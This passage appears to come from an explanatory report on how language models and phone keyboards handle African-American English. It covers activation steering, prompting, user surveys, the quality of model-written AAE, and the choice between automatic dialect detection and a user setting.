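This arrangement addresses a worry about better AAE data. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, note concerns that AI companies take the work of Black artists without credit or payment, and ask whether anyone should build models that reproduce Black speech at all. A Black institution that owns the data can set conditions and refuse uses it considers harmful. But restricted data helps fewer products. AAE writers who use another company's keyboard gain nothing from recordings that only Google and a few universities can use.

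The recordings would also be of limited use for auto-complete. At 150 words a minute, 600 hours of continuous speech would contain about 5.4 million words, compared with 156 billion in C4. Stoop and van den Bosch cite research showing that word prediction works best when the training text is the same kind of text that people are typing. A keyboard maker would therefore benefit more from AAE messages between friends, but these are harder to collect because every conversation includes someone else's words.

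Keyboards have one advantage over voice assistants in collecting natural AAE. The Howard team found little of it in existing speech data because many Black users change how they talk when addressing a device. People texting a friend have less reason to change how they write, unless the keyboard keeps correcting them.

### Steering a finished model

Activation steering changes a model's predictions without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a hidden state for every token, which is a long list of numbers that later layers use. If these numbers differ consistently between AAE and SAE, adding the difference should make the model behave more as it does after AAE text. The researchers did this in three steps:

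1. They ran 7,000 pairs of matching AAE and SAE openings through the model. In each layer, they subtracted the hidden state at the end of the SAE opening from the one at the end of the AAE opening. They averaged the differences and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave them a "dialect direction" for that layer.
2. They looked for the layers that mattered most. Using 1,200 AAE sentences, they added random noise to the model's representation of words such as "finna", then restored the undamaged hidden state in one layer at a time. They kept the four layers where this did most to bring back the preference for an AAE ending.
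3. While the model was running, they added a multiple of the direction to the hidden state of every token in those four layers.

If h is a hidden state and v the direction in that layer, the new hidden state is

h + βwv

where β is the overall strength and w is the layer's share of it. Layers that had more effect in the second step get larger shares, and the four shares add up to 1. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the average difference was (3, 4). The direction would be (0.6, 0.8). With β = 0.8 and w = 0.5, the software would add 0.4 times that, or (0.24, 0.32).

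The researchers chose β for each model using 1,000 pairs and tested it on another 2,000. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening and how steering changed perplexity on endings that matched their openings.

| Model | Unchanged | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuned | Steered | AAE perplexity, steered | SAE perplexity, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% | −13.3% | +4.5% |
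| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% | −3.5% | +19.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% | −6.6% | +2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% | −6.9% | +0.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% | −8.6% | +0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% | −5.3% | +1.3% |

Steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 points, more than any other method. It did little harm to predictions for SAE writers in most models. After SAE openings, the share of SAE choices changed by at most three points. Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic rose or fell by at most 2.5 points.

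Perplexity improved much less than the choices did. Even in Phi-4, where steering helped AAE most, perplexity was 3.8 times as high on AAE as on SAE, down from 4.6. The choice scores are also sensitive to where the sentences are cut, and cutting them at a different point raised some models' scores by about as much as steering did. In three of the six models, steering lowered AAE perplexity more than fine-tuning did, but the difference was less than one unit.

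Developers should not judge a remedy by the gap alone, because the gap can narrow when predictions for SAE get worse. Phi-3's ratio of AAE to SAE perplexity fell from 4.2 to 3.4, apparently a bigger relative drop than Phi-4's, but about five sixths of that change, measured in nats, came from worse predictions for SAE. A high β can make predictions worse for both dialects. At β = 1, Phi-4's perplexity on the 1,000 pairs rose from 122 to 140 for AAE and from 27 to 45 for SAE.

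The dialect direction comes from comparing real tweets with tidy translations by Gemini, so it probably reflects casual spelling and missing capitals as well as dialect. Steering with a direction learned from texts that differ only in dialect might have a different effect.

Three native speakers of AAE also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%, and the rest were ties. They found the steered version more natural in 63.3% of cases and the unsteered one in 10.6%. They flagged 5.1% of steered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of unsteered ones.

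The results are encouraging, but the raters belonged to the research team. They knew what steering was supposed to do and could sometimes have guessed which version was steered. They also found a lot of exaggerated AAE in the unsteered versions, which is odd because the unsteered models' main fault was supposed to be a preference for SAE. The researchers do not explain this.

### Asking the model to match the dialect

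Prompting takes less work than steering or fine-tuning because it changes only the model's instructions. The models chose AAE 5 to 10 points more often when the prompt included four worked examples, and 2 to 6 points more often when it included an instruction without examples. But the instruction was to treat the dialects as equivalent and judge only by meaning. It didn't ask for a continuation in the writer's dialect, so it was a weak test of what prompting can do.

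The researchers came closer when they asked for the "most stylistically consistent" ending, but this changed the share of AAE choices after AAE text by −6 to +7 points, depending on the model. So asking for a consistent style alone seems unreliable.

Anyone who builds a writing tool on a commercial chatbot can change the prompt, but steering and fine-tuning require access to the model. A keyboard maker controls its own model and could use any of these methods, but results from large models may not carry over to a small one on a phone. The researchers also warn that reversing the dialect direction could make the bias worse.

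### Do people want AAE suggestions?

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans when they would want a language model to use AAE. The seven scenarios included customer service, an educational avatar, and auto-complete for email and text messages. For each scenario, people could choose always SAE, always AAE, automatic detection, a switch they controlled, or no preference.

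Across the scenarios, most people wanted either SAE or a switch. They preferred SAE for email, and found automatic detection more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere. This makes sense for people who use both dialects, so a keyboard that predicts both equally well could still annoy people by offering AAE in the wrong context.

The survey has limits. Participants had to be familiar with AAE but did not have to write in it, and 81 of them had attended college. They were also imagining these products rather than using them, and someone who likes the idea of a switch may never turn it on.

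People may want AAE suggestions for their own writing without wanting software to address them in AAE. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked 12 students who regularly use AAE to rate written chatbot replies. The SAE replies got the best average score on every measure, including trustworthiness, and ratings tended to fall as the replies contained more AAE. In a second test, where eight raters judged speech, an African-American voice reading SAE text did better than a standard American voice.

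A chatbot that writes "finna" presents itself as a speaker of AAE, which can seem false. Some Black users of AI writing tools have also complained about this in interviews. A keyboard that offers "finna" to someone who uses the word only saves that person some typing. Chatbot ratings are therefore weak evidence against AAE suggestions, but a good reason for caution with tools that write whole sentences.

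### How good is the AAE that models write?

Language models can write text that looks like AAE, but they often use the wrong features or too many of them. Dunlap and McCoy asked three models for tweets in AAE and compared them with tweets from the TwitterAAE corpus. The table shows how often four features occurred per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
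| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Omitted "is" or "are" | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |

Llama used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people did, but habitual "be" only a tenth as often. Suggestions in these proportions would show writers the dialect's best-known marker far too often and rarely offer one of its most useful grammatical features.

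The results for longer texts are harder to interpret. Dunlap and McCoy asked the models to respond as an African-American man or woman from a particular city telling their life story in an interview. GPT-4o mini used negative concord 23 times per 10,000 sentences, compared with 515 in real interviews. But the prompt didn't mention AAE, so the result may show what the model does by default rather than what it can do.

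The life stories do show what can go wrong when a model is given a person's race. Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model and often found absent fathers, poverty, violent neighbourhoods, and escape through basketball or the army. Some stories also expressed pride in Black history and a wish to help the community. The models were given only the person's race, sex and city, and made up the other details.

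In the study by Sandoval and colleagues, Black Americans gave model-written AAE better reviews. The 228 participants rated continuations of real interviews and tweets on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The models had first been given several examples of real AAE. On whether interview continuations contained AAE features, the average rating was 0.18 for the human versions and 1.18 for GPT-4o mini's. Participants did not find most of the text mocking or offensive, but Llama 3's continuations of tweets scored 0.14 for mocking, compared with −0.79 for the human ones.

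Sandoval and colleagues regard the high scores for AAE features as a good sign, but the scores could equally indicate exaggeration, because real conversation between AAE speakers often contains no distinctive features. Raters in the chatbot study similarly complained that the models' AAE tended to sound like a young man's, although the models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged woman. Finch and colleagues suspect that the heavy use of altered spellings made the strongest versions seem offensive.

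These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The risk of caricature is also smaller for a keyboard that suggests one word at a time, because the writer has already chosen the topic and most of the words.

### Automatic detection or a setting

A keyboard should not guess a writer's race in order to choose a dialect. Race is a poor guide to the dialect of a message, and a stored guess about someone's race would be sensitive information. A larger model given this guess might also produce stereotypes like those in the life stories.

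Detecting the dialect from the text avoids some of these problems but is still difficult. De Timmerman and colleagues asked models whether each of five AAE features appeared in stretches of real conversation. With its reasoning mode on and its own instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 98% of the features, and 85% of its detections were correct. Without reasoning, 49% to 57% of its detections were correct, and GPT-4.1 mini did about as badly. A phone has to update its suggestions after every key press, which leaves too little time for a large model to reason.

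False alarms matter more when a dialect is rare. Suppose 2% of messages are in AAE, and a detector correctly flags 95% of them but also flags 5% of SAE messages. Only about 28% of the messages it flags will be in AAE. If the keyboard switched completely to AAE for those messages, most of the people affected would be writing in SAE.

The keyboard can also treat the dialect as uncertain instead of switching completely. It can give one of its three suggestion slots to the most likely AAE word, so an SAE writer loses only the third suggestion if the guess is wrong. The steering results also suggest that a strict detector may be unnecessary, because the models still mostly chose SAE endings when the researchers steered them after SAE openings.

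A dialect setting that the writer controls avoids false alarms, and anyone could turn it on without stating their race. De Timmerman and colleagues object to making people ask for their dialect, because this puts the burden on the people the software already serves badly. Their objection is strong if someone has to find the setting in a menu before the phone stops correcting "finna", but weaker if the keyboard already accepts AAE words and the setting only adjusts how often it suggests them.

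A single dialect setting for the whole phone would work badly for people who text friends in AAE and write to their managers in SAE. A keyboard could learn separately from each app or conversation and let the writer override it. For example, it could start with SAE in email and adapt to what the person types in text messages. This is close to what respondents to Sandoval and colleagues' survey preferred.
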